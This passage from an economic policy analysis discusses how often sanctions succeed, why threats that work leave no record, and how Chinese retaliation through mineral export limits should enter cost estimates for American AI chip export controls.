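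One argument against reviving CoCom is that a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides openly. But regular meetings and shared lists make cheating easier to detect, which repeated cooperation requires. A compromise would be a body that keeps a narrow list and names no target country. Each product added to the list increases the profit that allies give up, and products that matter little to security add almost nothing to what allies gain.

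### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known success rate for sanctions comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which studied 174 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. It scored each episode from one to four for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from one to four for how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counted as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. It could therefore count as a success even if the country only partly achieved its goal and sanctions were one of several causes. Some episodes had more than one target, phase or goal, so the study had 204 observations.

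| Goal | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Whether a case counts as a success can depend on where the cut-off is set. CoCom's controls on the Soviet bloc scored 3 for the result and 2 for the contribution, and the product of 6 counts as a failure. One more point for the contribution would have made them a success.

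Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of observations when the country imposing them had been on cordial terms with its target, and in only 19 per cent when relations had been hostile. This suggests that the United States is more likely to change Dutch policy on exports of chipmaking tools than to change major Chinese policies.

The Global Sanctions Database is larger, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Yalcin and colleagues define sanctions as restrictive measures that countries impose on a state to punish it, change its policies or address violations of international norms. For each goal, they record whether the sanctions succeeded totally or partially, led to a negotiated settlement, failed or are ongoing. According to Exel Magazine, the team puts the overall success rate of sanctions at 30 to 50 per cent.

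The success rate of sanctions can vary a great deal with how unfinished cases are counted. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, report that of the 455 cases that aimed to defend human rights, about 40 per cent ended in total or partial success, 5 per cent ended in a settlement, 15 per cent failed, and 40 per cent were still in place. The success rate is therefore about 40 per cent of all cases but about two-thirds of the finished ones. The verdicts also rely on statements by the sanctioning governments, which have a reason to declare victory when they want to end an old sanction.

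### Threats that work leave no record

A target that expects sanctions to hurt may give in to the threat alone. The sanctions that governments actually impose are then mostly against targets that had already decided to resist.

Suppose a government makes 100 threats. Sixty targets give in at once, and the government imposes sanctions on the other 40, of which 10 later comply. The imposed sanctions have a success rate of 25 per cent, but the policy as a whole has a success rate of 70 per cent. If the government also made another 100 threats that were ignored and then dropped, the overall rate falls to 35 per cent. Leaving out threats can make pressure look either less or more effective than it is, depending on how many were bluffs.

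The Global Sanctions Database does not record threats. In its early decades, large countries were no more likely than others to impose sanctions on small ones, and Felbermayr and colleagues suggest this is because threats alone were often enough. Hufbauer and colleagues do include some threats, and gave two of them the highest possible score. In the mid-1970s the US threatened sanctions against South Korea and Taiwan, which were exploring nuclear weapons, and both stopped.

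Pressure on chip suppliers creates the same gap in the data. If the Dutch government restricts ASML because it fears harsher American rules, the United States doesn't have to impose them, and a list of American penalties would omit a threat that worked.

### Why these rates say little about denial

Denial can succeed even if the target never makes the policy change that coercion seeks. Hufbauer and colleagues note that withholding key components "no doubt added years" to several nuclear programmes, including India's and Pakistan's. They still score these cases as failures because both countries built the bomb. An analyst who treated delay as the goal would count the extra years as a benefit.

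The nine successes behind the 31 per cent rate for weakening military potential are poor precedents for chip controls, even though that rate seems the most relevant one. In seven of them, including both world wars and the Falklands war, the sanctions accompanied military force, covert action or similar pressure. The other two are the threats against South Korea and Taiwan, both American allies. None was a peacetime technology embargo against a rival major power. CoCom is the closest case in the list, but its score mainly shows how hard it is to rate a delay on a scale of success and failure.

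### When restraint pays

A country that uses its leverage too freely may lose it. Clayton and colleagues explain why in a theory of economic coercion, with international payment systems as the example. Other countries first decide how much to rely on the dominant country's system. The dominant country then makes demands and threatens to cut off any country that refuses. Countries that expect these demands to take away all the benefit of the shared system build their own, even if it is worse.

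Suppose that using an American system is worth $100 billion to a foreign country. The country's own alternative is worth $60 billion if it invests early and $40 billion if it does not. Once the country depends on the American system, Washington can demand up to $60 billion, because refusing would leave the country with only $40 billion. The country foresees this, so it invests early in its own system and keeps $60 billion, and Washington gets nothing. If Washington could promise never to take more than $20 billion, the country would adopt the American system and keep $80 billion, and both sides would be better off.

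The argument assumes that other countries foresee the demands and can build an alternative in time, and that building one is more effective before a crisis than during it. Scale strengthens the argument, because each country that leaves makes the shared system less useful to the rest. Nvidia's CUDA platform has a similar property, since developers benefit from software that other developers have written for it. The promise must also be credible. Washington would be tempted to break it once others had become dependent, and Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations help to prevent this. Using chip controls as leverage in negotiations, as Washington did with the H20 in 2025, makes such promises harder to believe.

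The main objection is that a government trying to keep compute from China cannot wait to restrict sales. In the basic model, the dominant country wants payments and loses nothing when others use its system. But this government is harmed when China uses the compute, so promising to keep selling would defeat its purpose. It may also believe that the next few years matter most.

Suppose a control brings security worth $20 billion a year for four years, after which Chinese alternatives make it useless. Restraint, meaning not imposing the control, would preserve leverage worth $5 billion a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the control is worth $71 billion today and restraint $100 billion. At 10 per cent, the control is worth $63 billion and restraint $50 billion. A government that expects AI to be decisive soon is in effect using a high discount rate. Restraint would also gain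 little if Beijing was going to build its own chip industry anyway.

The argument is stronger for allies, whom the United States does not want to deprive of chips. The United States could keep strict controls on China and still promise Dutch, Japanese and Korean firms that it will not extend its claims over their products without agreement. That promise would give the firms less reason to remove American parts from their designs.

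### Chinese retaliation

China supplies most of the world's graphite, gallium, germanium and antimony, and Lind and Mastanduno report that it has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American export controls. It has also sanctioned individual companies and withheld approval for mergers. China warned South Korea that selling equipment containing Chinese rare earths to American military contractors would end South Korean access to them. These metals go into powerful magnets for motors, missiles and many other products.

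China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and related magnets in April 2025, after large increases in American tariffs. Within two months some foreign carmakers had paused production because they could not get magnets. An analyst should not attribute this damage to the chip controls, because it arose from a tariff dispute. It does show how quickly a shortage of a cheap input can halt production of an expensive product.

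The events of autumn 2025 are better evidence of retaliation against export controls. In late September, the US extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies on its export-control lists. On 9 October, China widened its rare-earth controls and claimed authority over some foreign goods with Chinese content, an approach similar to the American rules it had long criticised. The trade truce of November 2025 then suspended both sets of rules. The episode affected American policy but shows up little in trade statistics, because the widest Chinese rules had not yet taken effect. That summer, the US had also reopened sales of the H20 chip and chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals.

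China's October 2026 draft rules on AI technologies are too recent for trade data to show any effect. They exempt online access to Chinese models, so ordinary users should lose little at first, but companies that want to take the controlled technology abroad could lose more. The draft may not be retaliation, because China, like the United States, has its own reasons to keep valuable technology at home and might have proposed similar rules even without the American ones.

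Informal measures are even harder to count. The Global Sanctions Database excludes unofficial boycotts, which Felbermayr and colleagues say China has often used. It would therefore miss Beijing's pressure on companies not to buy the H200, which may partly be retaliation.

### Adding retaliation to an estimate

An analyst can list the possible responses to export controls, estimate the cost of each, and multiply that cost by how much the controls change the probability of the response. Using the full probability would count responses that might have happened anyway, since China might restrict minerals for other reasons.

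| Chinese response | Probability with the control | Probability without it | Yearly cost to the exporting country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | $0 |
| Slow licences for minerals | 35% | 15% | $4 billion |
| Near-total stop | 15% | 5% | $30 billion |

The expected cost is $5.9 billion with the control and $2.1 billion without it, so the control adds $3.8 billion. If the control brings security worth $10 billion a year and costs exporters $3 billion in profit, this added cost reduces its net benefit from $7 billion to $3.2 billion. The result depends mostly on the rarest response, a near-total stop. Raising its probability under the control from 15 to 25 per cent, and lowering the probability of no response by the same amount, would reduce the net benefit to $0.2 billion.

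Retaliation can also end the control, as it did in November 2025. If a near-total stop would make the government lift the control half the time, the chance of losing the control's $7 billion benefit, measured before retaliation, is 7.5 per cent. This reduces the control's expected benefit by about another $0.5 billion, although lifting the control early might also shorten the mineral shortage.

The calculation should include retaliation against allies, because it can break up the coalition. In the first payoff table, each supplier gets $5 billion when both restrict and $3 billion when both sell. If China imposed costs of $2 billion a year on each country that restricted, both would do no better by restricting than by selling. China could also punish only the country that gains least from the control. If that country went back to selling, the others would lose sales without stopping the supply.

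Preparation can also lower the expected cost of retaliation. If a stockpile of minerals reduced the cost of a near-total stop from $30 billion to $10 billion, the expected cost of retaliation under the control would fall by $3 billion a year, so the stockpile would be worth buying for anything less than that per year. It might be worth more, because a stockpile also gives China less reason to cut off supplies.
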